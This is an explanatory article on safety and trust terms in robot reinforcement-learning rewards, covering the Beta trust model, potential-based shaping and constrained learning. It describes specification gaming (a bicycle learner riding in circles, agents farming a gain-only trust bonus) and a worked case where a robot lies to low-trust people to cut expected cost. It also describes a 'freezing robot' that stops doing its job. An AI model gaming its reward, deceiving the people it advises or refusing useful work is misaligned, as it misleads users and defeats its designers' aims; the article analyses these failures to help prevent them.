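# Safety and trust terms in the reward functions of learning robots

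## Rewards, safety measures and trust measures

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Engineers write the reward function to describe a job, such as driving to a doorway or picking a screw out of someone's palm. A reward function that covers only the job doesn't reward the robot for slowing down near a child, or for keeping its advice good enough that a person will still follow it next week. Designers who want this behaviour add terms for it. Safety terms use measures of physical danger, such as collisions or contact force. Trust terms use a measurement or estimate of how far a person trusts the robot.

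### How a robot learns from reward

A robot's *state* covers whatever matters for its next decision, including the positions and speeds of its parts and the positions of nearby people and objects. Its *policy* is the rule that selects an *action* in each state. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take small objects from a person's hand. The state was only nine numbers, which gave the position of the gripper, the position of the hand and the velocity of the gripper. An action was three numbers, which gave a short movement along each axis of space.

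The reward function gives one number per step. Training aims at the total over a whole run, and it counts late rewards for less than early ones. If r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second and so on, the robot maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, usually lies between 0 and 1. "Expected" means averaged over the many ways a run could go, since the world is unpredictable and some policies choose partly at random. The objective is standard: *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives it for learning agents in general, and *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) for robots whose states and actions vary continuously.

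*ContactRL* uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. At 0.9, it would count for almost nothing. Trust builds up over many encounters, so training with a low discount factor gives little weight to the better cooperation that trust can bring later.

Most of this learning happens in simulation because collecting trial-and-error experience on a physical machine is often slow or dangerous, as Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of real-world results. They add that it is usually impossible to build an exact replica of the world. Mulkana and colleagues, for instance, trained their arm against a simulated hand that was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. A simulator can report every distance and force exactly, but a physical robot needs sensors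 to measure them.

### The composite reward

With both kinds of term included, the reward at each step is

R = R_task + w_s · R_safety + w_t · R_trust

The first part is the *task reward*. Anything added to it to steer learning is a *shaping term*, and the sum is the *composite reward*. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) uses "composite reward" for a task reward plus a trust reward. The weights w_s and w_t set how much task progress the robot should give up for a given reduction in danger or gain in trust.

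*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) describes a reward that weighs safety against reaching the goal for a robot moving among people. The robot gains 1 for arriving, and loses 0.5 for touching a person and 0.05 for touching an obstacle. One collision with a person therefore counts as much as ten collisions with obstacles, and cancels half the reward for arriving. Within 20 centimetres of a person, the robot also receives a small penalty that grows as the gap shrinks. At 10 centimetres the penalty is 0.0125 per quarter-second step, so ten seconds at that distance would add up to the same penalty as one collision with a person (ignoring the discount). The reward also includes a term for progress towards the goal, with a weight of 0.03, and a penalty for sharp turning, with a weight of 0.0075.

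Mulkana and colleagues trained the same simulated robot arm with and without a safety term in its reward, and the comparison supports adding one. When rewarded only for reaching the object, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons, their threshold for discomfort, in 52 per cent of runs. Adding a force term of equal weight reduced this to 13 per cent and left the completion time unchanged. Their published formula for the force term has separate branches for gentle and excessive contact, but both reduce to 50 minus the force in newtons, so a 10-newton touch earns 40 and a 70-newton touch loses 20. Reaching the object earns a bonus of 500, so even a hard contact scores far better than no contact, which may partly explain why 13 per cent of runs still exceeded the threshold.

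A safety term penalizes harm but does not forbid it. Designers who need a firm limit usually impose one outside the reward, either as a constraint that the learning algorithm must satisfy alongside its objective or as a *shield*, a filter that checks each command before the motors carry it out.

The motive for trust terms is a conflict that Guo and colleagues draw from earlier work. Maximising task reward often lowers people's trust in the robot, while maximising trust reduces task performance. A task reward does not account for what the person thinks, so a policy that finishes a job earns the same reward whether or not it loses the person's trust. Whether a trust term changes the best policy, and by how much, depends on its mathematical form. The best-understood form is potential-based shaping, which gives the robot the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one.

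### Safety measures and what a sensor must detect

*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) surveys learning methods, and every work it covers includes penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. Designers also use a few other measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) and *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulated testing ground for robots in crowds, define all the measures in the table below except contact force, which applies to robots that touch people on purpose.

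| Measure | Meaning | What the robot must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision count | Number of times the robot hits something in a run | The moment of contact, and what it hit |
| Minimum distance | Smallest gap between the robot and any person | The range to each person, as distinct from furniture |
| Time to collision | Time until impact if robot and people all keep moving in a straight line | Positions and velocities of everyone nearby |
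| Contact force | How hard the robot presses on a body, in newtons | The load at the point of contact, or close behind it |
| Jerk (abrupt motion) | Rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed | The robot's own motion, sampled often enough |

Jerk is the easiest term to measure, because a robot can read its own joints or wheels. Mulkana and colleagues penalise the change in step size between one action and the next, which is simpler still because it needs only the robot's own commands. Collisions can be harder to measure, because some designers set different penalties for walls, pedestrians and even different categories of people, so the robot has to recognise what it has hit.

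Time to collision can vary even when the distance is the same. Suppose a person two metres from the robot is walking towards it at one metre per second. If the robot is approaching at the same speed, the time to collision is one second. If the robot is stationary, it is two seconds. If the robot is stationary and the person is walking away instead, no collision is predicted. To calculate time to collision, the robot must track velocities and assume that people walk in straight lines.

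In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the "collision" penalty applies whenever the nearest reading from the robot's lidar, a laser rangefinder, falls below a safety threshold, so the robot is penalized before it touches anything. The robot is also rewarded for staying within a set distance of its user. A companion robot is meant to stay close, though the same closeness would count as an intrusion by a robot crossing a station concourse.

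Measuring contact force requires a sensor in the load path. The physical arm in *ContactRL* had one in its wrist that took 250 readings a second, and the researchers aligned its axes so that one pointed straight into the participant's palm. A wrist sensor registers only forces on the gripper, so it would miss a knock from the robot's elbow, and a reward based on that sensor would not penalize it.

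### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

None of these instruments can measure what a person thinks of the robot, and defining what a trust term should measure takes some care. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use automated systems, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Someone who does not depend on the machine has no occasion to trust it. Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See chose attitude because behaviour has too many other causes. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

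*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives a household example that helps distinguish the related ideas. A doctor moves an elderly man's monthly medical check-up, but an error keeps the man's new home robot from updating its calendar. The robot reminds him of the appointment, and the man, who has not checked the calendar himself, goes on the wrong day.

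His *trust* is the attitude he held beforehand, that the reminders would get him to his appointments. His *reliance* is his action of going without checking. The robot's *trustworthiness* is how reliable its reminders are and how well it conducts itself, regardless of what he believes. His trust is *calibrated* if it matches what the robot can do. He overtrusts the robot if he thinks its reminders are infallible when only seven in ten are right, and undertrusts it (Lee and See's word is "distrust") if he suspects every reminder even though 99 in a hundred are right. He might also trust the robot completely but phone the surgery anyway because his daughter insists, or think poorly of it but follow it because he can no longer read the calendar. In both cases, inferring his trust from how often he obeyed the reminders would give the wrong answer.

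Poorly calibrated trust in automation causes problems, whether it is too high or too low. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

People's trust in a robot can rise without the robot becoming more trustworthy, which is a problem for reward designers. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the robot and argue that neither trust nor trustworthiness can be inferred directly from the other, because trust also depends on the person, the setting and feelings. They prefer to aim for "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot whose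 abilities meet expectations and whose behaviour people can understand. A trust score alone cannot show that trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how the system performs.

### The Beta trust model

A trust term needs a number to work with throughout training, and stopping a person after every action to ask for one is impractical. Guo and Yang's answer is a *trust model*, a formula that predicts trust from the robot's record of successes and failures. It keeps two running totals, a for good experience and b for bad, and predicts trust as

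trust = a / (a + b)

A success adds a fixed gain to a, and a failure adds a different fixed gain to b. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1 whose average is a/(a+b). The starting totals and the two gains vary from person to person, and Guo and Yang estimate them from the trust ratings people give along the way.

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated people with a gain of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, starting from either a = 50 and b = 100 or a = 100 and b = 50. The table shows one step from each starting point, and adds a person with the same low trust as the first but ten times as much experience.

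| Start (a, b) | Trust | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100 | 0.33 | 60/160 = 0.375 | 50/170 = 0.29 |
| 100, 50 | 0.67 | 110/160 = 0.69 | 100/170 = 0.59 |
| 500, 1000 | 0.33 | 510/1510 = 0.338 | 500/1520 = 0.329 |

Guo and Yang built the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience. In the second row, a failure lowers trust almost four times as much as a success raises it. In the first row, however, the success changes trust very slightly more than the failure does, because a person who already expects little has less trust to lose. The last row shows trust stabilizing.

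The model also predicts that if the robot succeeds with probability r, trust will tend towards r·w⁺ / (r·w⁺ + (1 − r)·w⁻), where w⁺ and w⁻ are the gains for success and failure. With gains of 10 and 20, trust ends at about 0.82 for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and about 0.54 for one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If trust of 0.9 is right for a 90 per cent reliable robot, then someone who follows this model exactly will undertrust it however long they work together.

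Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. Automatic alerts that were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable helped them, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models restricted to the same inputs. For most participants, the estimated gain for a failure was larger than the gain for a success. The model fit some people better than others. Some people's trust swung widely in ways the formula did not follow, and four people reported almost no trust throughout.

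The model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, which fits poorly with a robot that is still learning. It also assumes that every task ends in a clear success or failure that the person sees at once. Later versions relax the second assumption. In Guo and colleagues' 2023 model, performance can take any value from 0 to 1, so a partial success adds to both totals. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the totals at every time step within a task. All three versions use the robot's performance as their input. According to the 2021 simulation study, a fuller model might include a robot's benevolence and integrity as well as its competence.

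A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of one they want but cannot measure directly. Minimum distance and contact force are proxies for safety, and a/(a+b) is a proxy for trust. *Specification gaming* is scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. It can happen without a malfunction, because training selects policies by their score, and the score reflects the designer's purpose only through the proxies.

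## What has been proved about shaping terms

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

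Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show the same mistake on a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step to the right. A step right followed by a step left then earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the learner can repeat the pair forever. Without discounting, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

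### A bonus for trust gains

A designer who wants a robot to win people's trust could easily make the mistake of rewarding each rise in trust and ignoring each fall. In the Beta trust model with gains of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, a person who starts with a = b = 40 has a trust of 0.5. Two successes raise trust to 60/100 = 0.6, and one failure brings it back to 60/120 = 0.5. The robot has earned a reward of 0.1 even though the person trusts it no more than before.

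If trust always swung between 0.5 and 0.6, every repetition would earn another 0.1. In the Beta model the swings shrink as experience accumulates, so the second cycle earns 0.071 and the third 0.056. This slows the farming but doesn't stop it. Ignoring the discount, the total still grows without limit and reaches 0.501 after thirteen cycles. A robot that never failed could earn at most 0.5, because its trust starts at 0.5 and cannot pass 1. The bonus therefore favours a robot that fails every third time over one that never fails.

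Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that on any loop, a gain-only bonus equals half of all the upward and downward movement in the score, which is more than zero unless the score never moves. They also trained simulated agents to cross a small grid and gave them a gain-only bonus for getting closer to the goal in a straight line. The agents did not learn the task in any of 20 runs. They moved in loops and collected about 11 points of bonus in a run that hit the time limit, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1.

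### Why a difference of potentials cancels

The remedy is to subtract on the way down what the robot earned on the way up. Potential-based shaping does this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s) (phi), its *potential*, and adds to each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give 3 points for a step to the right, but a step to the left now loses 3. The round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added anything.

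Discounting makes the cancellation a little less obvious. If the potential is the person's trust and γ is 0.9, raising trust from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. Lowering it back to 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.15, which counts as −0.135 because it comes a step later. The total is −0.095. Leaving trust at 0.5 for the same two steps would give −0.05 and then −0.045, which is also −0.095, so the robot gains nothing by raising trust and then lowering it.

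The same thing happens on every path. Over three steps the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The terms in s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. After N steps the sum is

γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this *telescoping*. If the robot carries on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, then γ^N tends to zero and the sum tends to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

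Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based term to the reward does not change the set of best policies. Near-best policies also stay near-best, as Klassen notes in a set of slides, because the differences in value between policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to terms that were not potential-based.

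They also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a shaping term must be potential-based to guarantee that the best policy stays the same without assuming anything about how the world responds to actions or what the task rewards. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.) Another kind of term may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, but the designer has to show it for that task.

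Many terms in use have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its reward functions, written by language models, are not potential-based, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A trust term that adds the current level of trust to the reward at each step has this weakness. If a person's trust stays at 0.8, the robot gains another 0.8 in reward for each step it delays finishing the job.

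### When the episode ends

Most robot training runs in episodes that end when the robot reaches a goal or time runs out. Then N is finite and γ^N · Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. This term also depends on the robot's actions, which determine the state where the episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step from the start. The first is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the robot prefers the worthless goal. The shaping term has changed the best policy even though it has the form that the theorem requires.

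Grześ restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at whichever state ends the episode. The final step then subtracts the potential the robot has built up. Without discounting, any constant works, if it is the same at every goal. In the trust example, a robot that finished with a trust of 0.8 would lose 0.8 on its last step, and its trust rewards over the whole episode would again sum to −Φ(s₀).

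### Best policies and learning

These results concern which policy is best, but a learning algorithm may take a long time to find that policy or may fail to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with a potential-based term makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts by valuing each state at Φ(s). Bahrpeyma cautions against extending this equivalence to every learning method, in particular to neural networks. The equivalence is still a good way to understand the term as the designer's first guess at the values, which the learner corrects through experience.

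Some potentials are better first guesses than others. In the grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, one task had a line of lava with a single gap. Agents with no shaping ended with a 76 per cent success rate. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised this to 93 per cent. A potential based on straight-line distance, which leads an agent up to the lava instead of to the gap, gave 61 per cent, though this was not clearly different from the result with no shaping.

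The rule about final states had a side effect in the same task. The potentials were negative (minus the distance to the goal), and stepping into lava ended the episode, which reset the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about +0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But the agents had not yet learned this early in training, and in the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 22.5 per cent without shaping. A guarantee about the best policy therefore does not protect a robot training on real hardware while it is still learning that policy.

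### A trust term that cannot add trust

Designers sometimes want the best policy to stay unchanged. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms with a model that estimates a task's progress from camera images. If these estimates are simply added to the reward, a robot may seek high scores for intermediate steps and fail to finish the task. They therefore used the estimate as a potential, so that finishing remained the best policy. With one human demonstration and about an hour of practice on the real robot, the success rate rose from near zero to 95 per cent.

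Trust is a different case, because a potential-based trust term that meets the conditions of the theorem cannot make the best policy build more trust than it would under the task reward alone. Suppose the best policy for a job leaves a person's trust at 0.4, and another policy does the job slightly worse but leaves trust at 0.9. The term shifts both totals equally, so the robot still chooses the policy that ends at 0.4. The term also cannot break a tie between two policies that do the job equally well. If trust helps with the task later on, because people follow good advice from a robot they trust, the task reward already counts that benefit.

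The same holds for safety. Hao (2026) deliberately gave up the guarantee in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars without observing their size or exact position. When the reward penalised only collisions, a gap of one millimetre scored as well as a gap of fifty, and the arm learned a path that came within 9.6 mm of a pillar. Hao added a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer. Moving away does not cancel the penalty already received. With this change, the arm came no closer than 47.9 mm, and its path was about 19 per cent longer.

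The wider gap mattered when Hao enlarged the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining the arms. Arms trained with the extra penalty still reached the goal safely in more than 88 per cent of attempts, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for arms trained without it. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 produced a margin in only one or two runs out of ten. A potential-based version of the proximity penalty might have sped up training, but the best path would still have skimmed the pillar. Designers who want more safety or trust than the task itself rewards have to change which policy is best, and they need to know what they will lose by doing so.

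### A bound on the cost of trust

Guo and colleagues limit that loss of task reward by controlling the final state's potential, which Grześ sets to zero. They consider a person and a robot who work together for N rounds and then stop. If the final state keeps its potential, γ^N · Φ(s_N) stays in the robot's total reward, so the robot is rewarded for finishing in a state with a high potential. The designer chooses ε, the largest loss of task reward they will accept, and keeps the differences in potential between final states small enough to keep the loss within ε.

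The proof takes a few lines. Write J(π) for the expected discounted task reward of a policy π, and J′(π) for its expected composite reward. By telescoping,

J′(π) = J(π) + γ^N · E_π[Φ(s_N)] − Φ(s₀)

where E_π means the average over runs of policy π. Let π\* be the best policy for the task alone and π′ the best policy for the composite reward. The task reward lost by using π′ is J(π\*) − J(π′). Substituting from the line above, and noting that Φ(s₀) cancels, gives

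J(π\*) − J(π′) = [J′(π\*) − J′(π′)] + γ^N · (E_π′[Φ(s_N)] − E_π\*[Φ(s_N)])

The term in square brackets cannot be positive, because π′ has the highest composite reward. So the loss is at most γ^N times the difference between the two average final potentials. If the designer keeps that difference below ε/γ^N, the loss is at most ε.

A designer doesn't know in advance where either policy will finish. Guo and colleagues therefore require the highest and lowest potentials among all reachable final states to differ by no more than ε/γ^N, a stricter condition that is easier to check. The check is simple in the Beta trust model because all possible final states lie on one line. After N rounds with K correct recommendations, where K is between 0 and N, the total for good experience has grown from its starting value a₀ to a₀ + w⁺K, and the total for bad experience has grown by w⁻(N − K).

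They choose a potential that is linear in the two totals, and make the difference in reward between a round that raises trust and one that lowers it as large as the condition allows. Many weightings achieve this equally well. They settle the matter by giving b a weight of zero, which leaves

Φ = ε · a / (N · w⁺ · γ^N)

### What this potential rewards

The paper stops at this formula, but putting it back into the telescoped sum shows what the robot actually earns for. The final potential, multiplied by γ^N, is ε(a₀ + w⁺K)/(N · w⁺). Subtracting the starting potential leaves a total shaping reward of

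ε · K/N − (ε · a₀ / (N · w⁺)) · (1/γ^N − 1)

The first part is ε times the share of recommendations that turned out correct, and the second is fixed before the robot does anything. So a robot trained with this trust term maximises its task reward plus a final bonus proportional to its accuracy.

Trust as such has dropped out. The gain w⁺ cancels in the part that depends on the robot's behaviour, so a person whose trust rises quickly and one whose trust barely moves give rise to the same bonus. The larger effect of failures, which the Beta model was built to capture, has gone too. Nor does this depend on giving b a weight of zero, since every weighting that solves the optimisation leads to the same ε · K/N. To pay the bonus, a designer would need only a count of correct recommendations and no model of trust at all. (The robot still needs a trust model to predict whether the person will follow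 its advice.)

This is arguably good, because a robot cannot collect an accuracy bonus by flattering people or hiding its mistakes. Within the Beta model, a higher K always means higher final trust for a given person, so the two goals are aligned. They diverge when a person's real trust depends on something other than accuracy. The robot would get the same bonus even if someone lost confidence in it because it was brusque or because they could not follow its reasoning.

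When Guo and colleagues set ε high, starting states with low trust had higher composite values than starting states with high trust, a result they call intriguing. The fixed part explains this, because the robot's total begins with a deduction proportional to a₀, the person's good experience at the start. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that the algorithm has more room to earn trust rewards when trust is low. With ε = 300, ten rounds, γ = 0.9 and a gain of 10, the deduction is about 280 for a person with a₀ = 50 and 560 for one with a₀ = 100. The largest possible accuracy bonus is 300 for both. The deduction lowers the composite value of the high-trust start without affecting which advice is best there.

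Discounting can also make the reward for a correct recommendation negative. A correct recommendation changes a to a + w⁺, and the robot receives γ(a + w⁺) − a, multiplied by a constant. At γ = 0.9 this is negative once a exceeds nine times w⁺. With a = 100 and w⁺ = 10, correct advice scores −1 and wrong advice −10. Guo and colleagues computed their best policies by planning, which compares total rewards, so the negative rewards did not harm their results. A robot that learned by trial and error would get a small penalty for each success, and the grid experiments give some reason to expect this to affect its learning.

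### One round of search and rescue

Guo and colleagues tested their term on a simulated mission in which a person and a robot search a series of sites. The robot enters each site first, scans for threats, and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, which takes time to put on. The total cost of each outcome is its health cost plus 0.2 times its time cost. The robot and the person share this cost.

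| Situation | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 health, 300 time: total 61 | 100 health, 50 time: total 110 |
| No threat | 0 health, 250 time: total 50 | 0 health, 30 time: total 6 |

At the first site, the robot estimates the chance of a threat at 0.06. The expected loss is 0.06 × 61 + 0.94 × 50 = 50.66 if the person wears the gear and 0.06 × 110 + 0.94 × 6 = 12.24 if the person goes without, so the honest advice is to leave the gear off.

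The person in this simulation follows advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite, a rule that Guo, Shi and Yang also used in their 2021 simulations. Suppose trust is 1/3 and the robot honestly advises going without gear. The person then goes without it one time in three and wears it two times in three, at an expected cost of 12.24/3 + 50.66 × 2/3 = 37.9. If the robot falsely advises wearing the gear, the proportions swap and the expected cost falls to 25.0. A robot that minimises expected cost will therefore give the false advice, which lowers that cost by 12.8 points.

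In a single-round mission, honest advice turns out correct with probability 0.94 and false advice with probability 0.06, so with the trust term added, honesty earns 0.88ε more in expected bonus. Honesty gives the higher expected total reward if 0.88ε exceeds 12.8, so ε must exceed about 14.6. The task loss is then 12.8, which is within the theorem's bound.

Repeating the calculation for other levels of trust shows where the robot switches between lying and honesty. With no trust term, it lies to anyone whose trust is below 0.5, because they are more likely to reverse the advice than to follow it. With ε = 30, in a one-round mission, it lies only when trust is below about 0.16. Once ε passes 44, it is honest with everyone. The plots in the paper show the same trend. With ε at zero the advice flips where a equals b, at 30 the honest region is larger, and at 300 it covers most starting states.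 The paper doesn't state the number of sites, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

The number of rounds, N, makes a large difference because the term spreads ε over all of them. For a ten-round mission with the same odds and the same trust, honesty in the first round requires an ε of about 146, ignoring how advice in one round affects trust in later ones. The last round requires only about 56, because task costs in late rounds count for less in the total, while a correct recommendation adds ε/N in any round. So a designer who fixes ε and then lengthens the mission weakens the incentive to be honest at the start, which is presumably when a new user is forming an opinion.

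Guo and colleagues describe the false advice as manipulative and set out to prevent it. On this one round, though, the truth leaves the person 12.8 points worse off than the lie, by the measure of time and health that both parties share. The case for honesty has to come from outside that measure, for instance from the value of a person being able to take advice at face value, and ε sets how many points to give up for it.

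### What the proof assumes

Guo and colleagues assume that the robot already knows how much each success and failure moves this person's trust, and that the person responds to advice by a fixed rule. Telescoping works for any number the robot keeps, accurate or not. So if a robot found the policy with the highest composite reward when working with a real person, its task loss would be within ε even if its trust model were wrong. But a robot that plans with a wrong model of the person finds some other policy, which the bound doesn't cover. If the distrustful person above ignored the robot and decided for themselves, honest and false advice would score the same, and lying would not save the 12.8 points that the robot expects.

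There is evidence that trust depends on more than a robot's successes and failures. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studied trust-aware assistance seeking with a robot that collected objects and could either try alone or ask its human supervisor for help. The model fitted to the participants' behaviour indicated that asking for help with a difficult object can increase trust. The version of the Beta model in Guo and colleagues' proof does not include requests for help, because they are neither successes nor failures.

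If a robot keeps refitting its trust model as it gets to know someone, the potential changes during use. Bahrpeyma, crediting Devlin and Kudenko (2012), explains that the theorem of Ng and colleagues extends to this case. At each step the robot must subtract the old state's potential as it was when the robot left that state, and add the new state's potential as it is when the robot arrives. The final potential must still be zero or otherwise independent of the robot's actions. Many learning algorithms store old experience and reuse it. If they update one of the two potentials in a stored step but not the other, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

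The assumption that the human follows a fixed rule matters because it turns a situation with two decision-makers into an ordinary learning problem with one. Grześ shows what can happen without it, using a game in which two players each pick a move. Two of the outcomes are worth 10 and 9, and a third, which they reach by failing to coordinate, is worth −10. Neither player has reason to settle for the bad outcome, but a large enough final potential on it makes heading there together a stable choice for both. The trust term of Guo and colleagues also relies on a nonzero final potential, and their bound doesn't cover a person who works out when the robot reverses its advice and starts planning around it.

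## Safety terms in robot-learning experiments

Hao's proximity penalty widened the safety margin but lengthened the path, and designers have three main ways of making such a trade-off. A *weighted penalty* subtracts from the robot's reward when it causes harm. A *constraint* limits expected harm, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty's weight until the robot keeps to the limit. A *mask* or *safety filter* rules out dangerous actions altogether. Masks delete options from a list, such as turning left when someone is standing there, and filters replace a dangerous command with the closest safe one.

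### Setting a price or setting a limit

With a weighted penalty, training looks for the policy π with the highest

J_r(π) − λ · J_c(π)

Here J_r(π) is the expected task reward over a run, and J_c(π) is the expected harm, which researchers call the *cost*. The designer fixes the weight λ (lambda) before training.

With a constraint, the designer picks a limit d instead, and training looks for the highest J_r(π) among the policies with J_c(π) ≤ d. Researchers call this problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. The usual way to solve it is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit back into a penalty with a movable weight:

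max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and then replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

where η (eta) is a small step size. The weight rises while the robot causes more harm than the limit allows, and falls when it causes less.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, take a slow one or stay where it is.

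| Choice | Task reward | Collision probability | Score with penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 0.05 | 10 − 0.05λ |
| Slow route | 8 | 0.01 | 8 − 0.01λ |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast route scores highest when λ is below 50, and the slow route when λ is between 50 and 800. Above 800, both routes score below zero, so the best policy is to stand still. Roboticists call a machine a *freezing robot* when it stops doing its job because every useful action is too risky.

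During training, a robot can freeze at penalties well below 800. If an unskilled robot hits something on 20 per cent of its slow trips, a penalty of 100, which would suit a skilled robot, gives a slow trip an average score of 8 − 20 = −12. Standing still scores more, so the robot stops making trips and never gets the practice that would make the slow route safe.

If the designer will accept two collisions per hundred trips, the best policy takes the fast route on 25 per cent of trips and the slow route on 75 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.02. It earns 8.5 per trip. No fixed weight makes this mix the only best policy. The fast route alone scores highest when the weight is below 50, and the slow route alone scores highest when it is above 50. At exactly 50, both routes and every mix of the two score 7.5.

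The Lagrangian method reaches the mix by alternating between the two routes during training. While λ is below 50, the robot takes the fast route, and each update raises λ in proportion to 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Once λ passes 50, the robot switches to the slow route, and each update lowers λ in proportion to 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. λ therefore takes three times as many updates to fall as to rise, so over the whole of training the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time. At any one moment, though, it takes only one of the routes, and if training stops while λ is below 50, the designer gets a robot that collides on five trips in a hundred.

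Real learners take time to respond to a new weight λ, which makes the swings larger. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to these swings. They damped them by making λ respond to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost was changing, as well as to the accumulated violation.

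Even the correct mix of fast and slow trips limits only the average risk. Someone who meets the robot on a fast trip faces five times the risk of someone who meets it on a slow one.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated obstacle courses for learning robots, with an argument for limiting unsafe behavior rather than penalizing it. If a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, reckless driving is profitable when the pay is high enough. A designer can more easily name an acceptable collision rate than guess which fine will produce it.

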